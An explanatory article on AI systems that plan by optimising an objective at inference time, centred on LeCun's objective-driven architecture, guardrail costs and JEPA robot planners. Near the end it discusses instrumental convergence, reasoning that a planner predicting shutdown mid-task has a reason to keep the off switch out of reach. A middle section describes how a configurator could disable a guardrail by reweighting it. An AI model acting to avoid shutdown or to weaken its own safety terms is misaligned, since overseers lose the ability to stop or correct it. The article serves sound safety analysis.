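# The safety of AI systems that act by optimising an objective at inference time

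## What does it mean for a system to act by optimising an objective at inference time?

An AI system acts by optimising an objective at inference time when it searches over possible actions, compares them by a numerical score, and carries out the one that scores best. Inference time is the period after training, when the system is in use and its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed. Most neural networks in use today instead turn an input into an output by a fixed series of calculations, and any aims they serve are implicit in their weights.

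Control engineers have used inference-time optimisation for decades. It became a proposal about AI safety largely through Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a pioneer of deep learning. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He proposed putting safety terms, or guardrails, into the objective itself. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write those terms, that a strong search will exploit any errors in them, and that the resulting systems are hard to verify. Both positions depend on details of the mechanism, which a single task can illustrate.

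### Two ways to move a cup

A robot arm has to carry a cup of hot coffee across a table to a saucer. A person sits at the table with a forearm resting close to the straight line between the cup and the saucer.

One way to control the arm is a feed-forward policy, a network that maps an observation (here a camera image) to an action in a fixed number of steps, without search. Engineers often build one by behaviour cloning, which means recording people as they steer the arm by remote control and training the network to reproduce their motions. If the people in the recordings steered around forearms, the network will probably do so too. But it contains no line that an engineer could read or edit to set the clearance at 20 centimetres. Language models also produce each token (a word or piece of a word) in a feed-forward way, although developers can combine them with search.

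The other way is to use a planner. It uses a learned model to predict what each candidate motion would cause, scores the predicted results and sends the best candidate to the arm.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner with a feed-forward policy on the same type of robot arm. The planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, uses a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. The feed-forward policy, Octo, had learned from over a million robot trajectories, and the team trained it further by behaviour cloning. In ten trials at each of two laboratories, the planner picked up a cup and put it down in the right place 80% of the time, while Octo did so 15% of the time. The two systems learned from different data, so the gap does not show how much planning contributed. Planning was slow, taking 16 seconds of computation per action.

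### The planning problem

A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the arm, the cup and the forearm are. An *action* is one command to the arm, such as a shift of the hand by a few centimetres. A *world model*, written f, is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The *cost* C gives each state a number that the system tries to make small. Researchers also call it the objective or the energy, and much of the literature speaks instead of reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. The *horizon* H is the number of actions the system looks ahead. The *planner* is the search procedure that looks for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. It has to solve this problem:

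choose a_0, …, a_(H-1) to minimise C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_H), where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

The search can vary only the actions. The states follow from them, because the world model uses each prediction as input for the next. Engineers call this chain of predictions a rollout.

A robot with a camera cannot observe the state directly, so a second network, the encoder, compresses each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that need not be interpretable to people. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, write this as z_t = Φ(o_t) and z_(t+1) = f(z_t, a_t), where o_t is the image and Φ the encoder. They train f on recorded triples of image, action and next image, adjusting its weights until the latent state it predicts is close to the encoding of the actual next image. At run time, the search adjusts the actions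 while the weights stay fixed.

In many of these systems, nobody has to program the cost function. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, the encoder converts it into a latent state, and the cost is the distance between that state and the last predicted state. V-JEPA 2-AC works this way. Because this cost depends only on the final state, in the coffee cup example a path that strikes the forearm scores the same as one that clears it, provided both end with the scene matching the picture.

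Designers therefore divide the cost into a *task cost*, which measures the distance from the user's goal, and a *guardrail cost*, which penalises unsafe predicted states whatever the task. In LeCun's lecture, the task cost applies to the final state and the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a set of constraints rather than as part of the cost, so the search for a low cost considers only plans whose predicted states satisfy every constraint.

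### One cycle of model-predictive control

Planners of this kind replan constantly, because a robot arm that planned once and then followed the plan with its camera off would go wrong as soon as one prediction was inaccurate. This scheme is called *model-predictive control*, and LeCun describes his own multi-step design as identical to it.

For the cup, each cycle begins with a camera image, which the encoder turns into the current state. The planner searches for a good sequence of, say, five actions, and the arm executes only the first. The camera then takes a new image, the observed state replaces the predicted one, and the planner searches again with the horizon moved one step forward. If the person shifts the forearm after the second action, the third search starts from an image that shows the new position. Some systems execute several actions before they replan, which saves computation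 but means the arm moves based on older information.

The world model usually isn't updated during this loop, even when its predictions turn out wrong. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) update the model after each executed chunk of actions. They report that a single small correction per cycle substantially raised success on goal-reaching tasks. Because the weights of such a system change during use, the model tested before deployment differs slightly from the one that later acts.

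Planning at inference time takes computation. For each plan, the planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tries 50 action sequences, each 5 to 25 steps long, in each of 30 rounds. That makes 1,500 rollouts, or 37,500 separate predictions at the longest length. A lighter design can be much faster. The planner in *Valdi* (2026) runs more than ten times a second on one graphics card.

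### Three ways of searching

*Gradient descent* treats the planned actions as adjustable numbers. The planner starts from a random sequence, rolls it out and computes the cost. It then uses calculus to find which direction to adjust each number to lower the cost, makes small changes in those directions, and repeats.

This works only if the world model and the cost function are both differentiable and have informative slopes. A guardrail that jumps from zero to a thousand at exactly 20 centimetres has a slope of zero on either side, so it gives the search no direction to move in. The search can also settle in a local minimum instead of the lowest one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) handles this by optimising 300 sequences in parallel for ten steps and executing the one with the lowest cost.

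Agrawal and colleagues also found that, in a maze task, their gradient planner lowered the predicted cost while barely reducing the real distance to the goal. After they retrained the world model on deliberately perturbed examples, gradient descent matched or beat a sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

The sampling planner in that comparison was the *cross-entropy method*, which needs no gradients. It starts with a broad, bell-shaped probability distribution over action sequences. It draws a few hundred sequences, rolls each out through the world model, computes their costs, and refits the distribution to the few with the lowest cost. It then draws again from the new distribution, and after several rounds the samples cluster around a low-cost plan. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes the method as treating the world model as a black box, since it only needs to feed in actions and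 read off a cost, and sudden jumps in the cost do no harm. The drawback is the large number of rollouts. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer sampling to gradients for navigation and for tasks in which a robot touches things, because it performs better there.

*Tree search* suits problems with a finite set of actions, such as board games. From the current state, the planner branches on each possible action, predicts the result, branches again and compares the paths. Ten possible actions and a horizon of five already give 100,000 sequences, so practical versions need the learned model to provide more than the next state. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning a transition, a reward, a policy and a value without reconstructing what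 the game looks like. The policy shows which branches to try first, and the value estimates how well things will go beyond the point where the tree stops. To use tree search on the robot arm, an engineer would first have to reduce its continuous motion to a short list of commands.

The formula describes an ideal. In practice, each method returns the best-scoring plan it finds, which may not be the best-scoring plan possible, so a real system's behaviour depends on the search as well as the objective.

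### Planning as a case of energy-based inference

Planning belongs to a wider family of methods. In *energy-based inference*, a function E(x, y) is low when an output y fits an input x and high when it does not, and the system answers by finding the y that minimises E(x, y).

Suppose the right output is always twice the input. A feed-forward network would compute y = 2x directly. An energy-based system could instead use the energy function E(x, y) = (y − 2x)² and search for the y that minimises it. For x = 3, it might start at y = 0, where the energy is 36. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 then moves y to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. Search is unnecessary for a problem this simple, but it helps when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a path through a maze.

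Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, apply inference-time optimisation to text and images. Their network scores how well a candidate prediction fits its context, and the system refines a random first guess by gradient descent on that score. It can take more steps on a harder prediction, whereas an ordinary transformer, the standard network behind language models, uses a fixed amount of computation for each token. They report that on language tasks, extra computation improved their models 29% more than it improved a standard transformer.

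Planning is a special case in which x is the current state together with the goal, y is the whole action sequence, and E is the summed cost of the rollout. The search is the same, but low energy in the planner means that someone has scored the future as desirable, rather than that the output resembles the training data, as it does in the text model. Part of that scoring can be a hand-written rule.

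### Changing the behaviour by changing the cost

Hand-written rules make the design attractive for safety, as the cup example shows. Suppose the cup starts 90 centimetres from the saucer, with the forearm 5 centimetres to one side of the direct line, two thirds of the way along. The planner looks three steps ahead and considers three plans: carry the cup straight across, swing it 20 centimetres out on the side away from the forearm, or leave it where it is. The task cost of each state is the remaining distance to the saucer in centimetres. The guardrail cost is 10 for each centimetre by which the cup's distance from the forearm falls below 20 centimetres.

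| Plan | Distance to saucer after each step | Distance to forearm after each step | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60, 30, 0 | 30, 5, 30 | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Detour | 63, 36, 0 | 39, 25, 30 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Stay | 90, 90, 90 | 60, 60, 60 | 270 | 0 | 270 |

The straight path has a task cost of 90 and the detour 99, so on task cost alone the planner chooses the straight path, which carries the coffee 5 centimetres from the person's skin. When an engineer adds the guardrail term, the detour's total cost is much lower than the straight path's. The change takes effect in the next planning cycle, without any change to network weights.

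The effect of that term depends on its numbers. If the engineer sets the penalty at 0.5 per centimetre instead of 10, the straight path's total is 97.5 and it beats the detour again, although the guardrail is still in place. With the penalty at 10 and the margin widened to 60 centimetres, staying put has the lowest total, at 270, compared with 959 for the detour and 1,240 for the straight path, so the cup never moves. Deleting the term is also as easy as adding it was.

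It is hard to add a rule such as "no left turns" to a feed-forward policy after training, which is why Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation World Models*, call current robot-navigation policies "hard-coded". Their planner instead minimises an energy with three terms. One rewards similarity to a picture of the destination, and the other two add large penalties for forbidden actions and for unsafe states, such as the edge of a cliff. They tested only rules about actions, such as moving forward before turning, which they enforced by setting the forbidden motions to zero. The plans obeyed every rule and lost little accuracy. The researchers did not test the penalty on unsafe states, which is the counterpart of the forearm guardrail.

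A cost can also steer an existing policy. In one experiment in *BayesFP* (2026), a robot arm has learned from 20 demonstrations to carry a toy to a saucer along a clear path. The researchers then put a mug in the way. None of the demonstrations included a mug, so any detour has to come from a collision cost that the researchers add at run time.

### Planning at run time and planning during training

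Chemical plants and refineries adopted model-predictive control in the 1970s and 1980s, using simple models that engineers fitted to data from plant tests. Chess programs were searching ahead through moves and replies even earlier. More recent systems plan inside learned latent states. In their survey, Wang and colleagues credit PlaNet with showing that this kind of planning could work directly from pixels.

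PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, instead used its world model to generate large numbers of imagined trajectories and trained a policy on them. A policy trained this way can act without running the world model. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026) does the same for a robot that moves among people. Two world models score the consequences of candidate moves during training, and the finished policy needs one forward pass per decision. For comparison, its experiments include a version that runs both world models at every decision.

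Some systems use a policy to propose actions and then optimise only over those proposals. Bar and colleagues drew 32 candidate paths from NoMaD, an existing navigation policy, predicted the outcome of each with their world model and kept the one with the lowest energy. This reduced the average path error from 1.93 to 1.78. Planning from scratch with the same world model reduced it to 1.13.

Researchers describe all of these systems as using world models, but a guardrail cost has a different role in each. A run-time planner applies it in every decision. The mixed design uses it only to choose among the 32 paths the policy proposes, so if all of them pass too close to the forearm, the chosen path will too. In a policy trained on imagined trajectories, the cost shapes the weights during training but isn't used at run time, so an engineer who wants a wider margin around the forearm has to retrain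 the policy.

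## How does LeCun's proposed architecture work, and where do its guardrails sit?

LeCun's safety proposal builds on a design for an autonomous agent that he published two years before the Harvard lecture, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). The position paper describes six modules and how they would work together. It contains no experiments, and LeCun says that almost all of its ideas come from earlier work. The design puts safety terms in the cost module rather than in a separate guardrail module, so their effect depends on what the cost module can read and which other modules can adjust it.

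### The six modules

| Module | Receives | Returns | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor signals, such as camera images | An estimate of the current state | Yes |
| World model | A state and a proposed sequence of actions | Predicted future states | Yes, mostly from observation |
| Cost: intrinsic cost | A current or predicted state | The immediate cost of that state | None, designers fix it |
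| Cost: critic | A current or predicted state | A forecast of later intrinsic cost | Yes, on stored states and later costs |
| Actor | The current state and the slope of the cost | An action sequence, then its first action | The search needs none, the fast policy does |
| Short-term memory | States and their costs | Stored values on request | Fills up during use |
| Configurator | Signals from all the other modules | Settings for the other modules | Left open |

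In the coffee example, the configurator would first prepare the other modules for the task, perhaps by directing perception towards the cup, the saucer and the forearm. Perception, the actor, the world model and the cost module then run a cycle of model-predictive control, and the memory stores the states and their costs.

LeCun calls this procedure Mode-2, after System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. Mode-2 occupies the agent's only world model, so the design also has a faster Mode-1, a feed-forward policy. A guardrail can affect Mode-1 only through the policy's earlier training.

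### Fixed drives and a learned forecast

The cost of a state s is the sum of the intrinsic cost IC and the critic's output TC (for "trainable cost"), and each of these is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u_1 IC_1(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v_1 TC_1(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

For a robot, one intrinsic term might measure excessive force on the arm, another dangerous heat, and another a low battery. LeCun wants these terms to be immutable, meaning that neither learning nor outside interference can change them, so that the agent's behaviour does not drift.

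The intrinsic cost covers only the state in front of it. A hand moving quickly towards a forearm has hit nothing yet, so a term that measures contact force gives it a cost of zero. The critic supplies the missing foresight. While the agent plans and acts, the memory stores triplets of a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. In training, the critic receives an old state and learns to predict an intrinsic cost recorded some time later. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared error

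(IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ))²

where τ is the earlier time and δ is the delay.

Suppose the hand approaches the forearm at time 10, when the intrinsic cost is 0, and touches it at time 13, when the cost jumps to 50. The critic receives the state from time 10 and outputs 5. The target is 50, so the squared error is 2,025, and training adjusts the weights to raise the output. After many such examples, the critic gives a high cost to the approach itself, and the planner can avoid it without simulating the motion through to contact. The stored states can also be the world model's predictions, so the critic could learn from collisions that never happened. But its targets are always intrinsic costs. If no intrinsic term assigns a cost to contact with people, the critic can't learn to predict one, however many collisions are stored.

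In LeCun's design, the cost is a known function inside the agent, so the agent can calculate the cost of a state that has not happened. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards and the agent does not know the reward function, so it has to learn by trial and error, acting to find out what the reward is.

### Following the slope back to the actions

The design assumes that every module is *differentiable*, meaning that we can use calculus to find how a small change in its input would change its output. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the purpose is to let each module estimate the slope of an objective with respect to its own input and pass that estimate back to the modules before it.

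In a simple example, a hand moves along a line towards a saucer 10 centimetres away, and the world model predicts that each command moves the hand by half the command's value in centimetres. The actor proposes two commands of 4, so the predicted final position is 4. The cost is the squared distance from there to the saucer, which is 36. The slope of the cost at that position is −12, and each extra unit of command adds half a centimetre, so the slope with respect to each command is −12 × 0.5 = −6. A negative slope means that a larger command lowers the cost. With a step size of 0.5, both commands rise from 4 to 7, the predicted position becomes 7 and the cost falls to 9.

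The same multiplication works through a long chain of predictions and a large neural network, but not through the physical world, which provides no formula. An agent without a world model would therefore have to try slightly different motions and compare the results, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous. He also allows for gradient-free methods such as tree search.

### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

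LeCun proposes a world model called a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts latent states. He argues against predicting the next camera image pixel by pixel because much of an image is both unpredictable and irrelevant, like the leaves of a tree moving in the wind.

A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs x and y, such as a stretch of video and what follows it. One encoder turns x into a latent state s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. Since more than one future may be possible, the predictor can also take a latent variable z, which stands for whatever x leaves undecided. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork in the road, z is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. The energy is the prediction error:

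E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures distance.

If training reduced only this error, the encoders could output the same constant for every input, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. To prevent it, LeCun proposes to keep s_x and s_y as informative as possible about x and y while making s_y easy to predict. Training must also limit the information in z, since otherwise the predictor could ignore s_x and copy the answer from z. One method, VICReg, makes each component of the latent state vary across examples and discourages components from duplicating each other.

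Latent states make a guardrail harder to build, because the cost module has to take them as input. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner from the coffee-cup comparison, the encoder turns each image into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448 numbers, none of which is labelled "forearm". *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes JEPA's latent vectors as opaque to any later component that does not itself learn.

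Some rules avoid this problem. V-JEPA 2-AC also receives the hand's position as ordinary coordinates, and its actions are changes to them, so an engineer could write a rule that keeps the hand out of a fixed zone without interpreting the image. A rule about a person's forearm needs another network to estimate where the forearm is. That network could be one of the "prediction heads" described in LeCun's paper, which designers can attach to a JEPA and train to output quantities that matter for a class of tasks. This training also encourages the latent state to retain that information. Errors in the head's estimates would carry over to any guardrail that used them.

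### Planning at several levels

Detailed predictions go wrong over long periods. A driver can predict the car's path over the next few seconds from the movements of the wheel and pedals, but for a whole journey can only predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun therefore stacks JEPAs. The lower one makes detailed short-term predictions, and the upper one takes the lower one's latent states, discards more detail and predicts further ahead.

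Planning runs from the top down. The upper level searches for a few abstract actions that lead to the overall goal, such as "drive to the station" and "catch the train". Each abstract action is a condition that the lower level has to satisfy, and a cost at the lower level measures how far a predicted state is from satisfying it. The lower level then searches for detailed actions that make this cost small. With more levels, the same step repeats down to individual movements. LeCun describes this as a greedy procedure and suggests that optimising all levels together would work better.

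### From drives to guardrails

LeCun described the cost in terms of animal motivation. In slides for an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) summed up the cost module's job as computing "discomfort", and the position paper two months later speaks of pain, pleasure, hunger and instinctive fears. Some of the drives it lists are protective, such as a high cost when the agent is near a fire or wielding a dangerous tool. Others give the agent things to pursue, including curiosity, human company and praise. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run. The configurator sets a particular task by changing the cost's weights or using the critic to set a subgoal.

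In talks in 2023 and 2024, LeCun instead divided the objective into a task cost and guardrail costs, which he calls the *task objective* and the *guardrail objectives*. The guardrails are immutable. For a plan of H steps, the total is

T(s_H) + the sum of G_k(s_t) over every step t and every guardrail k

where T is the task objective and G_1, G_2 and so on are the guardrails.

The later version changes the terminology more than the calculation. In the 2022 paper, the agent already adds up the cost of every predicted state, so a protective drive would also have applied along the whole trajectory. The larger change is the source of the agent's goals. An agent with a fixed drive for curiosity has something to pursue even when nobody has given it a task. In the later version, the user supplies the goal and the fixed terms restrict how the agent reaches it. LeCun presents this as safety by design.

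The talks also place guardrails at every level of the hierarchy, whereas the paper's account of hierarchical planning has a goal cost at the top and subgoal costs below, with no separate safety terms. Guardrails at a single level would miss some hazards. An upper-level state that covers ten seconds may record that the cup has reached the saucer but not how close it came to the forearm, so only a lower-level guardrail could protect the person. Conversely, the lower planner may not look far enough ahead to predict that a subgoal will leave the cup on the edge of the table. Levels can also conflict. If the upper planner chooses a subgoal that the arm can reach only by passing too close to the person, the lower guardrail assigns a high cost to every route, and in a strictly top-down procedure the upper planner gets no feedback about this until it plans again.

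### Who sets the weights?

The paper leaves the guardrail code unspecified, which matters for safety. LeCun gives examples of what the intrinsic terms should respond to but no formula for any of them. A sensor can measure excessive force, but a term that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent would need some way to recognise pain. Critics doubt that anyone can write such terms reliably.

The other question is whether the configurator may adjust the guardrails. LeCun calls the intrinsic cost immutable, but he also has the configurator set the weights u_1 to u_k so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. A guardrail can then lose its effect while its code stays the same. In the coffee example, cutting the penalty to a twentieth of its value was enough to send the arm back along the straight path, and the configurator could do the same by changing one weight.

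LeCun recognises part of this risk. He recommends that the configurator make only simple changes to the intrinsic cost, by reweighting its terms, because more complex changes could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". But reweighting is enough to disable a term. Keeping the guardrail weights constant would prevent this. LeCun's use of the word "immutable" in the later talks suggests that he intends something like this, though the 2022 equations do not require it. He also describes the configurator as the least understood part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

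### What researchers have built

The most developed parts of the architecture are the world model and the planner. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC in two stages. First, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from 22 million videos by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of each video. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on about 23,000 recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts, with no labels for reward or success.

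V-JEPA 2-AC chooses each action using the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 candidates, refines them over ten rounds and looks a single action ahead, which takes 16 seconds per action. The same method with Cosmos, a model that predicts video, took four minutes per action with only 80 candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC reached a target position in every trial, but grasped a cup in only 65% of trials and a box in 25%. Its predictions were also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before settling on one.

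V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% success rate at picking up a cup and putting it down also depended on people supplying three pictures: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination and the finished scene. When *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated the task with only the final picture, V-JEPA 2-AC never succeeded. To fetch a cup, the hand may first have to move away from its position in the final picture, and an objective that measures only similarity to that picture penalises the move.

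The paper's own planner solves this with two levels, much as LeCun proposed. A long-horizon world model predicts a sequence of latent states that leads to the goal. The first state becomes the target for a second planner, which works out the motor commands. Both levels replan as new images arrive. Given one picture, the system successfully moved the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. Its failures were mainly perception errors, such as misjudged depth, and near misses.

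In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead enlarged the world model, training models with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Planning with the largest model takes several seconds on multiple graphics processors. Given one picture of the goal, it grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. A feed-forward policy called π0.5, which takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but in none of the lifting trials. The comparison is loose because the two systems were trained differently and received their goals in different forms.

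| Planner | Pictures of the goal | Pick-and-place success | What the cost measures | Guardrail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Three | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | Distance to the current goal picture | None |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, later test | One | 0% (cup and box) | Distance to the goal picture | None |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | One | 70% (cup), 60% (box) | Distance to the goal, and to the next subgoal | None |
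| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One | 27% | Distance to the goal picture | None |

All four results come from tests on the same make of robot arm, but with different objects and set-ups. All three planners used the cross-entropy method on the robot, so none of these tests involved LeCun's idea of using the gradient of the cost to adjust the actions.

*H-JEPA* (2026) more closely matches part of LeCun's proposed hierarchy. It trains several levels of JEPA together, and the upper levels discard fast-changing features that they cannot predict over their longer horizons. Planning with the hierarchy worked better than planning at one level and needed less computation, but the system has not yet controlled a physical robot in a closed loop. Learning such a hierarchy from video without recorded actions, which LeCun named in 2022 as the first open question, also remains future work.

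### The missing guardrail cost

As the table shows, none of these robot planners includes a guardrail cost. Each optimises only how closely a predicted latent state matches a target. The planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) likewise compares imagined latent states with that of a goal. V-JEPA 2-AC limits each movement of the hand to about 13 centimetres, but Assran and colleagues introduced the limit because larger movements were unlike the training data.

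Zholus and colleagues placed a kitchen appliance between a simulated robot hand and its target. Small models left the hand stuck on the wrong side, while models with more training found a way around. The planning objective contains no penalty for touching the appliance, so the experiment does not test collision avoidance. The hand goes around because pushing against a heavy object gets it no closer to the target. A person's forearm would give way, so the same planner might not avoid it.

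A guardrail added to these planners would also be limited by their prediction of a single future. LeCun's design samples several values of the latent variable and can choose a plan by the average and spread of the resulting costs. If the person will probably keep still but might reach for the saucer, a planner that predicts only the likelier future doesn't penalise the straight path for the chance that the person reaches. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate design despite its name, predicts a probability distribution over latent states. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, it has so far been supported only by theory and toy experiments.

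Other researchers have put protection outside the cost. Kim and colleagues designed JEPA-Shield, which discards plans that break its safety constraints. *GURU* (2026) proposes a JEPA planner for spacecraft and nuclear reactors and treats it as one bounded component of a larger system. It adds symbolic verification, a gate that detects situations unlike the training data, and a way for the system to refuse to act. Neither design tests LeCun's proposal that fixed terms in the cost can provide this protection.

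### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris company that develops world models. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and would not follow the usual start-up path of releasing a product within three months. The company also plans to publish open-source code.

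LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI launched without a product or research result of its own. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) reported that AMI had a dozen researchers, planned to have 50 within six months, and was targeting applications where reliability, controllability and safety are essential, such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported that LeCun told the RAISE conference in July that large language models are a dead end and that he had left Meta to build world models.

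Michael Rabbat, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, now leads AMI's work on world models. In September 2026 he said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans publicly, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

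## Why do its advocates expect it to be safer than a language model?

LeCun expects an objective-driven system to be safer than a language model because its aims are in a cost function that it must use to score every plan. Engineers can write at least part of that function by hand. A language model's aims are instead spread through its weights, and developers adjust them by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of good behaviour.

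LeCun has a commercial interest in the comparison. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he told the VivaTech conference in June that improving language models was a slow route to human-level AI, and that his startup, AMI Labs, was building the alternative.

### Safety by design

In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that a language model gets its objective from the prompt. He called this a very weak specification, because a prompt's effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. In his own architecture, he said, the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

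Suppose a language model controls the robot arm, and its prompt tells it to keep well away from people. Whether the arm avoids the forearm depends on how the model learned to respond to such instructions during training. The planner, by contrast, uses the 20-centimetre margin as a number when it calculates the score of every plan.

LeCun also doubts that fine-tuning can ever cover enough cases. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he said developers can train a model on common questions, but the training will always miss many rare ones, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail on something basic. He was talking about wrong answers, but the argument extends to safety training, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in its usual form may comply with an unusual version of it. In his account, a planner can handle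 a situation it has never met because it works out the consequences of its actions instead of recalling a trained response.

The same property makes a planner easy to redirect. People can give it a new target state, and it will search for a way to get there without retraining. The guardrail in the coffee example changed just as easily. An engineer can also read a hand-written guardrail before the system runs, which nobody can do with an aim spread over billions of weights. This advantage applies only to the hand-written terms, because the critic and any forearm detector are about as hard to read as a language model.

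In his Harvard slides, LeCun proposed that developers share guardrail objectives on open-source platforms. He compared writing them to making laws, which people already use to shape the behaviour of companies and other "superhuman entities". Open code would let many people find faults in a guardrail, but it would also let anyone who downloads the system delete the guardrail. LeCun answered that the "Good Guys' AI police" would take down hostile systems.

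The phrase "by construction" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the design ensures only that the planner compares plans by their predicted cost. If the cost leaves out a hazard, or the world model fails to predict it, the planner can work as designed and still hurt someone. LeCun accepts part of this in the Digital Watch transcript, where he said that designing objectives and guardrails that prevent dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", although he thought it feasible.

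LeCun expects ordinary engineering to solve the problem, and compared the chance of a dangerous AI system to the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up. Aircraft are that safe because engineers spent decades improving them. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems also need testing and official approval, but that chatbots do not, because their potential for major harm is small. He also expects progress to be gradual, with machines as clever as a rat or a cat arriving well before machines as clever as a person, which would leave time to learn how to make them safe. The comparison therefore describes where he thinks AI safety will end up, as no objective-driven system has a safety record like an airliner's.

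### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun rejects the assumption, behind many fears about advanced AI, that a very intelligent machine would want power. He calls it a mistaken projection of human nature onto machines. In his slides, he states that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even among people. In a tweet quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that most people have no trouble leading groups of people smarter than themselves. He expects people to direct intelligent machines in the same way.

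The usual objection, called *instrumental convergence*, is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, even if it has no drive to dominate, because both help it reach the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Parlons Futur, a French site, reproduces an exchange in which Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. He added that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.

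The first answer doesn't cover the period before the cup is delivered. If a person switches the arm off halfway, the cup stays far from the saucer and the task cost stays high. A planner that can predict this has a reason to keep the switch out of reach. In a task with no end, such as keeping a refinery's output steady, that reason never disappears. So LeCun's reply depends mainly on the safeguard terms.

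Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. He would hardwire two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, which would work like instincts in animals. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he would also add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

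The rule about the arm resembles the forearm guardrail. A cost function for submission or empathy would be much harder to write, because it would have to depend on what people want and feel.

### The argument from multiplying errors

LeCun also has a mathematical argument that language models are "doomed". A language model produces one token after another. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

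P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01 and the answer is 500 tokens long, about a page of text, the result is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For a 50-token answer, it is about 61%. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable" without a major redesign, and that such models could not be made factual or non-toxic.

The calculation is right if each token has the same chance of being wrong, whatever came before it, and if an answer that has gone wrong can never be corrected by later tokens. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions. The first four rows of the table all average five wrong tokens in 500.

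| Assumption | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and permanent | 0.7% |
| The model later corrects 90% of its errors | 61% |
| The model later corrects 99% of its errors | 95% |
| All errors fall in one tenth of the answers, 50 in each | 90% |
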